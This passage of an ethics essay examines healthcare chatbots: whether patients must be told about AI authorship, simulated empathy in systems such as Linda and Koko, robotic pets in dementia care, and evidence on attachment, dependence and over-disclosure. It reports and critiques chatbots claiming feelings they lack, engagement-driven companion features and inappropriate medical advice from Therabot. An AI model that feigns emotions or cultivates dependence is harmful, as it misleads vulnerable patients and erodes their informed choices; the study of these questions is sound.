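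*Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) offers two tests for identifying which false beliefs do damage. Under the intention test, a false belief undermines someone's autonomy in a decision if they need to be right on that point for their choice to match what they intend. A traveller who wants to reach Oxford but boards a train to Cambridge by mistake has not done what she intended. If she boards a train that terminates at Oxford, wrongly believing that it continues to Manchester, her mistake does not undermine her autonomy, because she has still chosen a train that takes her to Oxford.

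Marchegiani takes her materiality test from *Montgomery*, a 2015 British court ruling on what doctors must tell patients. On this test, a false belief matters if a reasonable person in the same position would take the point into account when deciding. The ruling also covers anything the doctor should know would matter to the particular patient. Marchegiani leaves that part out in writing about online services, but a clinic should apply it, because a doctor may know that one patient doesn't care who writes the replies and that another has complained for years of never hearing from the doctor personally.

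### Linda is "relieved"

Hippocratic AI built Linda to phone people with heart failure after they leave hospital. Kreitmair transcribed a demonstration call from the company's website, in which an actor plays Albert, a 74-year-old patient. Linda gives its name and the hospital's, and says it is his "AI chronic care manager". It asks whether he wants to talk a little first or get straight to the point. When he agrees to talk, it tells him, "I'm relieved you're back home," and adds that being in one's own space is always comforting. An on-screen caption reads "Expresses empathy." Linda then asks how many grandchildren he has and what breed his dog is, before turning to his medicines.

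Albert has no reason to think he is speaking to a human, because Linda identified itself as an AI almost at once. No clinician presents Linda's words as their own, although "Dr. Brown asked me to check in on you" would mislead him if the hospital simply enrolled every patient it discharged. The remaining concern is Linda's claim to be relieved. Kreitmair writes that Linda no more expresses empathy than a refrigerator expresses remorse. Someone less certain about machine consciousness could still object to the claim, because the company has no evidence that Linda was relieved. It designed the system to produce such sentences because they sound kind.

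Defenders could reply that nobody takes the sentence literally. Callers who hear a recorded voice apologise for keeping them waiting don't think the recording is sorry, and if Albert hears Linda in the same way, he has no false belief. But Linda's expression of relief is about Albert and comes in the middle of a conversation about his family, so he is more likely to take it literally than he would an apology played to every caller.

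They could also call it a harmless fiction. Bakir and McStay accept illusions that users recognise and enter willingly, for instance as entertainment, and someone who downloads a companion app to play at friendship may meet that condition. But Albert did not agree to make-believe when he agreed to a chat, and patients who answer a call from their hospital have every reason to expect what they hear to be sincere.

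By Marchegiani's tests, the harm depends on what Albert does next. If he takes his tablets and reports his weight either way, it matters very little whether he thinks Linda was relieved. But his belief in her concern matters a good deal if he tells her he has been breathless at night and then doesn't ring the clinic, because he assumes that anyone so concerned about him will chase it up. An expression of worry is informative because people who are worried about someone tend to act on it.

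The company's evidence doesn't show what patients believe. According to its website, Linda outscored human nurses on caring about patients and getting to know them as people, in an unpublished survey of "hundreds of nurses and physicians". The questions were worded as though Linda had talked to the respondents, but Kreitmair notes that they seem only to have watched the demonstration video.

### Who knew what at Koko

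Koko is a free online service where people describe their troubles and other users, who are not therapists, reply with encouragement. For a few days in October 2022, Koko let those helpers ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft their replies. The helper could edit, send or reject each draft. About 4,000 people were involved, and helpers sent about 30,000 messages this way.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the experiment on Twitter on 6 January 2023. He wrote that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones, but that the approach failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". This caused an uproar because readers took him to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from distressed people and told them later. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that they had misunderstood and that "people"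 meant himself and his team. He said that Koko had described the feature to users when they joined, and that each AI-assisted message had carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) first gave the impression that recipients had been unaware for a time, but the magazine later updated the article with his account.

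Other versions of the Koko story still circulate. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues repeat a claim that Koko deceived its users by substituting ChatGPT for their peers. The model was not ChatGPT and, if Gizmodo described the feature correctly, it did not replace the peers, who decided what to send. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that users could often tell when a reply came from a bot and disliked it once they knew. Morris's clarification to Gizmodo suggests that he and his colleagues, rather than users, reacted this way.

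The helpers certainly knew, because they had to ask for a draft. The recipients were probably shown a notice, but the only source Gizmodo, New Scientist and Scientific American give for this is Morris. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan said that whether clients knew was murky and that the experiment was "highly unethical" if they did not.

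Even if every message carried the notice, the notice was unclear. "Koko Bot" means little to someone who has forgotten the explanation they clicked through when they joined. "In collaboration" could describe a helper who rewrote the bot's draft or one who only pressed send. Koko also promised to connect its users with "real people who truly get you", according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. Morris reported that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. In that time, a helper might have read and understood a stranger's post and approved a fitting reply, or might not have. So a recipient who knew that a bot had helped and that a person had sent the message could still wrongly believe that somebody had understood them.

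Morris ended the test because the messages "felt kind of sterile" and he preferred those in which he could sense a person. That was one man's impression, and recipients rated the test messages higher than the kind he preferred.

No ethics board reviewed the experiment. Morris defended it, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology, by saying that Koko had only tried out a product feature, that everybody consents in order to use the service, and that the study would have been exempt from consent rules at a university. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in digital tools, told Gizmodo that anyone testing technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, because people who seek this kind of help are vulnerable. Joining a peer-support service is weak evidence that someone has agreed to an experiment on it.

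### PARO and people with dementia

PARO, the furry robotic seal that care homes use with dementia patients, doesn't speak, so no one can be mistaken about who wrote its words. Patients could still wrongly believe that it is an animal or that it enjoys their company. Its makers encourage the second belief with the slogan "creating emotional connections through touch and technology". Kreitmair observes that patients are usually not the ones who call such robots deceptive.

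Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 researchers and health professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*. One had seen people with dementia mistake robots shaped like pets or babies for real ones. Another, who claimed to be "an unbelievably honest doctor", felt that using the robots meant deceiving people. This doctor didn't object to giving a person with dementia a stuffed toy, but thought that staff presented PARO as something else. A third interviewee saw no ethical problem, arguing that a child playing with a toy car on the lawn isn't being betrayed. This person thought that what counts is the patient's comfort, provided that nobody uses the robot to replace human beings.

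Comparing PARO with a stuffed toy shows how much depends on the carer. A carer who puts a toy seal in a patient's lap leaves her free to imagine what she likes, but one who adds "he's been missing you all morning" has told her something false. PARO falls between these cases because it responds to touch, which suggests a living creature even if the carer says nothing.

Robot pets may well do some good. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites a systematic review of 11 studies of robots that don't speak, mostly plush pets, used by people with dementia. The review found that the robots could reduce agitation, anxiety and loneliness, but rated the studies as low to moderate in quality. People may also grow calmer while stroking a robot that they know is a robot, as many do with a soft toy. If so, carers don't need to let them believe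 that it is alive.

### The case for telling patients

Marchegiani's argument for disclosure concerns chatbots that people take for human beings. Applied to health care, it runs like this:

1. People can only make decisions that reflect their own values if they are right about the things that bear on those decisions.
2. Who or what is answering bears on what patients decide, including how far to trust a reassurance and how much to reveal.
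3. Patients can't reasonably work this out for themselves, whereas the clinic knows.
4. The clinic has more power than the patient, and may have an interest in saying nothing.
5. The clinic should therefore tell them.

She illustrates the second step mainly with a fraud in which strangers text parents, pretend to be their child with a lost phone, and ask for money. The parents intend to help their child, but because they are mistaken about the sender, they do something else. She argues that undisclosed chatbots run a milder "hi fellow human" version of the scam, in which people are polite and forthcoming with them for reasons that apply only to human beings.

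She supports this with a 2019 experiment in which chatbots tried to sell people a product. Those that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as experienced human workers. When customers knew that they were dealing with a chatbot, sales fell by 80% and the conversations became shorter. Marchegiani concludes that the uninformed customers were mistakenly following the norms of human conversation. Perhaps the informed customers disliked bots and turned down an offer that would have suited them. In either case, they took the chatbot's identity into account, which is all that the materiality test requires. A business might prefer not to disclose that it uses a chatbot because doing so could reduce sales.

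In a 2023 study that Marchegiani cites, people trying to tell humans from AI unaided were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Models have become considerably more fluent since. The participants were also playing a game in which the aim was to tell the difference, and it would be strange to expect the same of someone who has written to a clinic about chest pain.

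The imbalance of power is the step in the argument that most clearly gets stronger in medicine. A patient may have only one clinic within reach and depend on it for her prescriptions, whereas a shopper who dislikes a chatbot can go elsewhere. Marchegiani herself compares this to informed consent, where the law already expects the better-informed party to disclose information.

Relevance to care supports a duty to tell patients whose *judgement* they are relying on. The duty to tell them who chose the words is weaker, except where patients value the words themselves. If a patient is told that a lump is probably harmless, any reasonable person in her position would want to know whether the doctor had considered it, and would care much less about who typed the reply. Who wrote a message about opening hours affects nobody's decision, so this argument gives no reason to disclose it.

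### Whether a bare notice helps

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby doubts that merely telling patients that AI was used helps them. Her doubt is understandable. A line at the end of a message such as "AI may have assisted with this reply" doesn't tell the patient which part software wrote, whether anybody checked it, or what she can do if she is unhappy about it. After seeing the line twenty times, she will stop reading it, yet the clinic can consider its duty done.

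Such a line still removes the belief that a human being wrote everything, so it is better than silence. But patients do need what the objection describes, which is a reason to improve the notices rather than drop them. A useful notice would name the person who read the reply and give a way to reach them. Ferrario and colleagues found many calls for transparency about AI, but little on how disclosure should work over a long series of conversations or alongside a warm, human-sounding style. Nobody can yet offer clinics a wording that reliably leaves patients with the right beliefs.

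Some authors cited in Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' review argue that deception makes chatbots more effective. One has proposed letting users choose a "deception mode" with more human-like features. Users who turn it on know that the features are for show, so it would be closer to a fiction they have agreed to than to deceit. This reasoning doesn't justify misleading patients who were never given the choice.

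### Whether approving a draft makes it the clinician's own

On one view, a clinician who reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it has made the words her own, so the patient is not misled. Similarly, politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, mourners receive printed cards with a signature at the bottom, and HealthLoop's surgeons could send emails from a script written months before.

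The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* gives some support to each side. Clinicians remain legally responsible for messages sent under their names, which fits the idea that they have adopted the words as their own. But the briefing also warns that sending AI drafts in this way "could be a form of deception", since patients expect messages from their care team to represent genuine human judgement. It adds that patients may accept or even prefer the drafts if they bring quicker answers.

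If a doctor really adopts a drafted message as her own, the patient is not deceived about the feeling behind it. A doctor who reads "I'm sorry this has dragged on for so long", finds that she is sorry, and sends it has told the patient the truth. If she sends it unread, she becomes liable for the message without having adopted what it says. A sincere message therefore needs the judgement that the strong version of "augment, not replace" demands.

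It deals less well with the belief about authorship. Everybody knows that presidents have speechwriters, so a borrowed phrase doesn't mislead an audience. Patients don't generally know that portal messages may be drafted for the doctor, although they may learn this as drafting tools spread. Until then, some will take a thoughtful paragraph as a sign that the doctor chose the words with care. This hardly matters for a repeat prescription, but a widow may value a doctor's letter mostly for the effort behind it, and she could reasonably feel cheated to learn that there was none.

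### Kind deception in dementia care

Disclosure can't prevent deception for some people with dementia. They may not understand that PARO is a machine, or may understand but forget by the afternoon, and a carer who keeps correcting them will only cause distress.

Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, proposes a rule of "minimally-necessary deception" for care robots, which allows deception if the person's health or wellbeing requires it and if it does no more harm to their dignity and autonomy than a human carer would. Robert and Linda Sparrow, whose work Tamir summarises, reject this. They think we have a duty to see the world as it is and that illusions are unlikely to serve our real preferences or interests, so even well-meant deception is wrong. Amanda and Noel Sharkey judge each case by its consequences, such as whether people come to trust a robot with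 decisions it can't make, or lose human care because of it.

A duty to see the world accurately is demanding for someone who can no longer do so, with or without a robot seal. The Sparrows' point about preferences is harder to dismiss. Berridge and colleagues asked 825 American adults, with an average age of 64, to imagine that they had dementia and that their main carer let them believe a talking artificial companion was a real human being. Sixty-nine per cent said they would be uncomfortable with this, including 44% who would be very uncomfortable. Respondents over 64 liked the idea less than younger ones did. Nearly all the respondents were white, and most were confident with computers. The question also concerned a machine that passes for a person, and people may mind less about one that passes for a seal. But the results make it difficult for a carer to assume that someone with dementia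 would not have minded being deceived.

About three in ten would have been comfortable, so it makes sense to ask people while they can still answer. Most of Wangmo and colleagues' interviewees favoured advance directives for this kind of technology. They also thought that staff should later watch for signs of distress and treat them as a withdrawal of consent. Tamir would have carers seek the person's own agreement whenever their capacity allows it, and otherwise turn to a surrogate guided by the person's earlier wishes. Tamir acknowledges that patients can consent to a convincing robot only if they understand that it isn't what it seems, which may spoil the effect.

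Under this narrow exception, the duty to disclose is owed to the family or surrogate instead of the patient, but only while the patient cannot use the information. The exception does not apply to Linda, whose patients can follow a discussion of their medication. Even with PARO, staff can minimize the deception by letting a patient enjoy the robot without claiming that it is alive, and by answering truthfully if she asks.

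### Design choices that reduce deception

Developers and clinics can prevent much of this before any patient sees a message, but they have little evidence to guide them. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers have not yet properly defined and tested techniques for making chatbots less human-like. Each choice below is therefore justified by the false belief it would remove. A clinic could check whether a choice had worked by asking a sample of patients who or what they thought had written their last message, and whether they thought that person or system was worried about them.

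The simplest change is to stop software claiming feelings in the first person. Linda could have told Albert, "Many people are glad to be home after a stay in hospital, and some are nervous too. How has it been for you?" This acknowledges what he may be feeling and asks about it without claiming that Linda feels anything. In the terms of Randhawa and colleagues' framework, software can offer an interpretation more honestly than an emotional reaction, because it can show that someone's situation makes sense without being moved by it. The result may sound cooler, which is a real loss for patients who would have liked the warmer version and not been fooled by it.

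Removing the human name and face, as Kreitmair recommends, would also make it clearer to patients that the exchange is purely practical. But the market is moving the other way. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* identified some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store and describes an industry that offers human-like avatars, often unrealistically attractive ones. Changing the appearance won't be enough, though. A faceless program that tells patients it is "so proud of you" has the same problem as Linda, because the deceptive part of a chatbot is its human-like conversation, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues.

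Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues accept in *All Too Human?* that the effects of human-like features are often benign. A 2025 meta-analysis that Ferrario and colleagues cite found that such features improve people's responses to text chatbots, though only slightly on average. If the gain is that small, a clinic loses little by doing without them. Ferrario and colleagues sensibly suggest that features which merely make a system easier to use are more tolerable than those that imitate demanding human capacities, such as empathy, or roles, such as friend and therapist.

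Notices of authorship should be accurate about the particular message. The drafting software records whether anyone changed the text, so it could add "AI drafted this reply and Nurse Okafor revised it" or "AI drafted this reply and Nurse Okafor approved it without changes". Staff may dislike sending the second notice, which might encourage them to read drafts more carefully. A standard footer saying "your care team has reviewed this message" is worse than a vague one if nobody has, because it replaces one false belief with another that the patient has more reason to rely on. The notice should also appear on the message itself. Koko's explanation at sign-up shows how little we can rely on something people read months earlier, if they read it at all.

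Clinicians shouldn't send a draft that they would not sincerely say, whether it states facts or feelings. "I've looked carefully at your results" is false until the doctor has done so, and "I've been thinking about you" is usually false. Developers can make the rule easier to follow by leaving such sentences out of drafts and giving the clinician an optional space for a personal line. A doctor who has nothing personal to add can still send an honest reply that says the results are normal and gives a number to ring if anything changes.

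## False intimacy: attachment, dependence and over-disclosure

False intimacy is a patient's sense of a mutual personal bond with a system that cannot return it. It can develop even when she knows that she is talking to software and does not believe that it has feelings. She only has to respond to the system as though it cared about her, for instance by feeling guilty when she neglects it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about such bonds, lists this guilt as a sign of them, along with a fear of losing the AI.

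People can evidently feel a bond with a chatbot without believing that its empathy is real. Almost all of the 21 chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* regarded AI empathy as a programmed imitation, and most said that a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them. They still valued its empathy. One explained that you "fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting. Honest notices and wording may therefore correct a patient's beliefs about a chatbot without changing how attached she is to it.

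### How it differs from a therapeutic alliance

Psychotherapists want their patients to feel some bond with them. This supportive bond is part of the therapeutic alliance, or working alliance, in which patient and therapist also agree on the goals of treatment and the tasks that will achieve them. In face-to-face therapy, patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better. The bond is meant to help treatment, and a good therapist expects the patient to need it less as she recovers. In false intimacy, the patient starts coming back for the relationship itself.

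Someone who opens an app every evening may be practising its exercises or seeking its company, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of users, those who reported a stronger alliance with their chatbot also used it more often (a correlation of 0.26), which fits either explanation. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* quotes the philosopher Şerife Tekin, who doubts that a person can form this kind of alliance with a bot, because it depends on a therapist taking up the patient's concerns. Her doubt applies mainly to the bond, since a patient can decide that an app's breathing exercises suit her even when no person is responding to her.

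In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) measured the three components of alliance separately. They studied CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation to people with cancer through a scripted chatbot called Lumy. Lumy uses the patient's nickname, expresses empathy and celebrates achievements. After four weeks, 117 users rated their alliance with Lumy, and the researchers compared these ratings with the users' distress at ten weeks.

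| Component | Average rating (1–5) | Correlation with later distress |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with Lumy | 4.04 | −0.10 |
| Agreement on goals | 3.46 | −0.19 |
| Agreement on tasks | 2.79 | −0.20 |

A negative correlation means that users who gave higher ratings were less distressed later, after adjusting for initial distress, sex, age and expectations. Users rated the bond highest, but only agreement on goals and tasks had a statistically significant association with lower distress. The correlations are small, and the difference between them may be due to chance. Many users also gave the bond nearly full marks, which makes any association with it harder to detect. But earlier studies of digital treatments found the same pattern, so a clinic shouldn't take patients' fondness for its chatbot as evidence that the treatment is working.

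### Therabot

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, reported in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot, Therabot, or to join a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks. They could then keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

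Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. All three groups improved more than waiting-list controls, but that comparison can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of getting any attention at all.

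Users' alliance with Therabot averaged 3.59 on a scale from one to five. Dartmouth describes this as similar to what patients report for human therapists, while a later review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, calls it moderate. Both descriptions may be fair, but nobody in the trial saw a human therapist for comparison. The scores varied a lot (standard deviation 1.27), so some users must have felt much closer to Therabot than others.

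Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend." They often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. The average user spent about six hours with Therabot and sent 260 messages, which gives little sign of widespread compulsive use. But the trial measured symptoms, alliance, engagement and satisfaction, and none of these would show whether a user had come to depend on Therabot as a friend.

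During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, including medical advice. The trial is therefore evidence for a chatbot that clinicians watch closely, and Heinz said no generative AI was ready to operate on its own in mental health care.

### How the bond forms

False intimacy often begins when a chatbot seems to understand more than the person has told it. One interviewee in the privacy study said a chatbot had identified reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned. He felt "seen and understood" and became more willing to explain what had happened to him in the past. Such details can help a chatbot fit its next reply to him even better.

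The user also learns that the chatbot always replies. A friend called at 3 a.m. may be short-tempered or not answer, and a therapist has other patients. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found a recurring worry that people will come to prefer a chatbot because it is always available and positive.

A chatbot's memory also gives users something like a shared past with it. An interviewee whose father had died said her chatbot recalled their earlier conversations and told her why her feelings made sense. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' discussions of companion chatbots, cites research in which memory, responsiveness, personalisation and repeated contact created a sense of reciprocity even in users who knew the system was artificial.

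Knowing that a chatbot is artificial can even help a person bond with it. Another interviewee said he could tell ChatGPT more than he could tell a person, because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. A reminder that he was talking to a machine would have reassured him.

Patients may be more susceptible to false intimacy than most people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika could become attached to it when they were distressed and isolated and it gave them emotional support. Serious illness often brings both distress and isolation. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* singles out survivors of trauma and early neglect, who are often both deeply mistrustful and overly credulous. They may find simulated closeness disturbing, or trust it too much.

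### Experiments on emotional reliance

The largest experiments concern general use by adults who were not seeking treatment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a companion by using a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards or away from a trait. The chatbot joked, simulated emotion, talked about itself and showed interest in the user when steered towards companionship, and was formal and distant when steered away from it. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and asked them to talk to it about either emotional matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

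The companion-like versions made people feel more understood than the distant ones did (by 10 points out of 100) and sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points). They were no more helpful, and made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the distant versions, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points, while sadness when conversations ended rose over the same month.

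Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction, in which people go on wanting something they like less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern. Combining a companion-like chatbot with emotional conversation added roughly one person with the pattern for every 11 exposed. A chatbot that comforts patients would usually involve both. But "wanting" here meant growing sadness at the end of a chat, which is an early warning sign and far short of clinical dependency.

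In the same experiment, some participants' chatbots could draw on previous conversations. People clearly noticed, but this had little effect on attachment. Companion-like versions seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing. Over a month, at least, a chatbot's manner seems to matter more than its memory.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer ended the study lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. Participants chose how long to use it, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

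Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. After allowing for time spent, an emotionally expressive voice produced less dependence than plain text, and personal topics produced less than open-ended conversation. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional topics increased reliance. The two teams used different models, measures and comparison topics, which may explain the conflict. Still, Fang and colleagues' results make it hard to blame warmth in general for dependence.

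In Fang and colleagues' study, people who thought that ChatGPT shared their emotions were more dependent on it, and those who thought it could recognise their distress and express concern socialised more with other people. These are only correlations, but they give a reason besides honesty to prefer software that acknowledges a patient's feelings over software that claims to have its own.

In a third experiment, also on general use, researchers randomly assigned 296 new university students to three groups. Every day for two weeks, the first group texted a fellow student they had been paired with, the second talked to an AI designed to be a supportive friend, and the third kept a one-line journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness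 Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did.

None of these experiments lasted longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced it or whether people who already spent less time with others used the chatbots more.

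### What an attached patient stands to lose

Dependence can be painful even for someone who recognises it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, one user felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. A patient may also become unable to settle a worry without the chatbot. If she asks it about every twinge and feels better each time, she gets little practice at tolerating uncertainty and will struggle to cope when the service is down.

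Disclosure is harder to judge because doctors need patients to be frank. A patient over-discloses when she reveals more than she would have if she had thought about who could read it. Almost all the interviewees in the privacy study said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had told one about grief and trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy, but a few typed instead of speaking because they found it too easy to get carried away when they spoke.

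A few interviewees also assumed that an empathic chatbot would be safer. One reasoned that anyone who built a chatbot for empathy would make security a priority. Patients are even more likely to assume that a chatbot is safe if their hospital recommends it, since they are used to medical confidentiality. The researchers interviewed only people who had already found a chatbot empathic, so we can't tell how common these habits are. Most interviewees didn't think the chatbot cared about them. They opened up because it understood their situation and gave useful advice, which suggests that people can over-disclose without any false intimacy. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest this, since participants' comfort with disclosing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, and companion-like behaviour added only about 2 points.

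Evidence is thinnest on withdrawal from human care. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it might happen. Simulated empathy can lead users to overestimate how much therapeutic help a chatbot can give, and chatbot advice that conflicts with a therapist's can damage the patient's relationship with the therapist.

These predictions are plausible, but the experiments above measured loneliness and social contact, not whether patients kept their appointments. Almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment during the trial. Using it may have led some of them towards a therapist and discouraged others from looking for one. A clinic could check for these effects by comparing referrals and missed appointments between patients who use its chatbot and those who don't.

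### When a one-sided bond helps

For someone with no other support, these risks may be worth taking. Dartmouth's Jacobson says there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and some patients avoid providers because they fear stigma or judgement. In a Chinese study reported by Hedrih (2025) in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, severely lonely students who kept using Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a survey that linked attachment to both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

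This is a persuasive case for letting people keep a bond that helps them, but a weaker one for building a bond into a treatment, because researchers have not shown that the bond itself causes the improvement. Therabot's users may have improved because it taught them techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The bond with Lumy was not clearly associated with lower distress, and companion-like behaviour brought no lasting benefit in the British experiment. Perhaps affection keeps patients using a treatment long enough for it to work. To find out, researchers would have to give some patients a warm chatbot and others a plain one, with the same therapy, and compare how many finished it.

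The example of the Canadian students also suggests that a service should look for human company for a patient before it offers a chatbot. Two patients with the same illness could text each other at very little cost. That won't suit somebody who is too ashamed to talk to anyone, and the example may not apply as well to patients, because new students have more in common than most strangers do. For a patient who fears judgement, a chatbot might be most useful for rehearsing what she will eventually tell her doctor.

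### What a service owes when the system changes or closes

A patient who is attached to a chatbot can lose it overnight. The company may go bankrupt, the hospital may switch suppliers, or an update may change the chatbot's manner so much that it seems like somebody else. Diel and colleagues list sudden shutdown among the risks in the literature, and the questionnaire on human–AI bonds includes people who experience the deletion of an AI's memory as something like a breakup.

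A patient who loses access to a chatbot loses a routine, a source of comfort and perhaps the only listener who knew her history, even though the chatbot never cared about her. If the health service encouraged her to rely on the chatbot, it has a duty to her when it takes the chatbot away, as a clinic does when a therapist leaves.

At a minimum, the service should warn patients well in advance, explain why the system is closing and give them the name of a person to contact. Staff should phone those who used it heavily or mentioned suicide, because a notice inside the app may not be enough for them. The service should also tell patients what will happen to their conversations and let them keep a copy before the company deletes them. It should announce a major change of model or personality in the same way. The hospital can't rely on a bankrupt company to do any of this, so it needs a notice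 period in its contract and its own list of users.

Patients may also want to say goodbye to a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues gave participants that option at the end of the month, and 44% accepted even though it took extra time. Most did not feel worse afterwards, but 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the most distant version did, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four. A farewell should therefore be kind, but it needn't claim that the chatbot will miss the patient, since fairly neutral versions upset hardly more people than the companion-like ones.

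### Designing for a limited bond

Limiting the chatbot's role has the best experimental support. A clinic can present its system as a tool for a stated purpose, such as practising relaxation between appointments, and leave out invented memories, flirtation and talk of friendship. In the British experiment, plainer versions were just as helpful and caused less attachment, and people came to like them more over the month. Clinics will have to ask for such versions, because the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the moderate level of companion-like behaviour at which attachment peaked.

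A chatbot that refers patients to a named clinician gives them someone else to trust. It could say, "Your nurse, Ms Okafor, can talk this through with you tomorrow. Shall I send her a summary?" It should hand over to the clinician when a patient is in danger, and also when she keeps returning to the same worry. Clinicians can help by asking about chatbots at the first appointment, including those the clinic didn't supply. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* suggests asking, without judgement, whether any have been important to the patient, and advises against demanding to see private conversations. Staff supervised Therabot during its trial, which shows that such supervision is possible, but the trial didn't test whether handover reduces attachment.

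Reminders that the chatbot is a machine will probably do little about attachment, because most users know that already. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found proposals for reminders to see other people and for daily limits on use. Reminders to see other people seem more promising, but they were clearly not enough in Fang and colleagues' study. ChatGPT brought up the value of human connection in about 23% of its text messages, more often than in either voice mode, yet text users still became more dependent than voice users. The researchers didn't vary the reminders separately, so the reminders may have helped a little.

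People confide readily even in a chatbot with a distant tone, so data limits are needed whatever the tone. The privacy study recommends that a chatbot not probe for details when someone only wants to be heard. If it needs to know more, it should explain why and accept a refusal. The researchers also propose deleting sensitive conversations after a limited time, and note that nobody has yet tested these measures. A health service can't delete everything, since a disclosure about chest pain, for example, belongs in the medical record. It could save the clinical facts, show the patient what it has saved and discard the rest.

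Developers should leave out features meant mainly to prolong use, such as streaks, pleas to stay and messages saying the chatbot has missed the patient. *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* points out that engagement has become an important measure of success for these products, although in therapy it may be a sign of dependence. On a phone, a prompt to practise an exercise can look identical to a prompt to come back and chat. A hospital can make the difference clearer by paying the supplier for patients who recover, or who move on to the care they need, rather than for minutes of use.

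Patients should also know from the start when the treatment will end. A clinic could offer eight weeks, reduce the prompts halfway through and finish with a conversation between the patient and her clinician about what helped. Therabot's trial came close to this by stopping the prompts after four weeks but leaving the chatbot available. At eight weeks, users still had milder symptoms than the waiting-list group, so they evidently didn't need daily prompts to keep the benefit.

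## Discomfort when patients learn that empathy is automated

Some patients grow attached to a chatbot, while others recoil from it. A message may comfort a patient until she learns that software wrote it, and then the same words can seem hollow or like a technique for handling her. Even an honest notice at the top of the message can cause this reaction.

People react differently to the same software. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* gathered comments from people who had used a chatbot to think through stressful situations. One user found its "mimicking empathy" annoying, and another said it was "trying too hard". A third thought a message was kind even though they knew it was automated.

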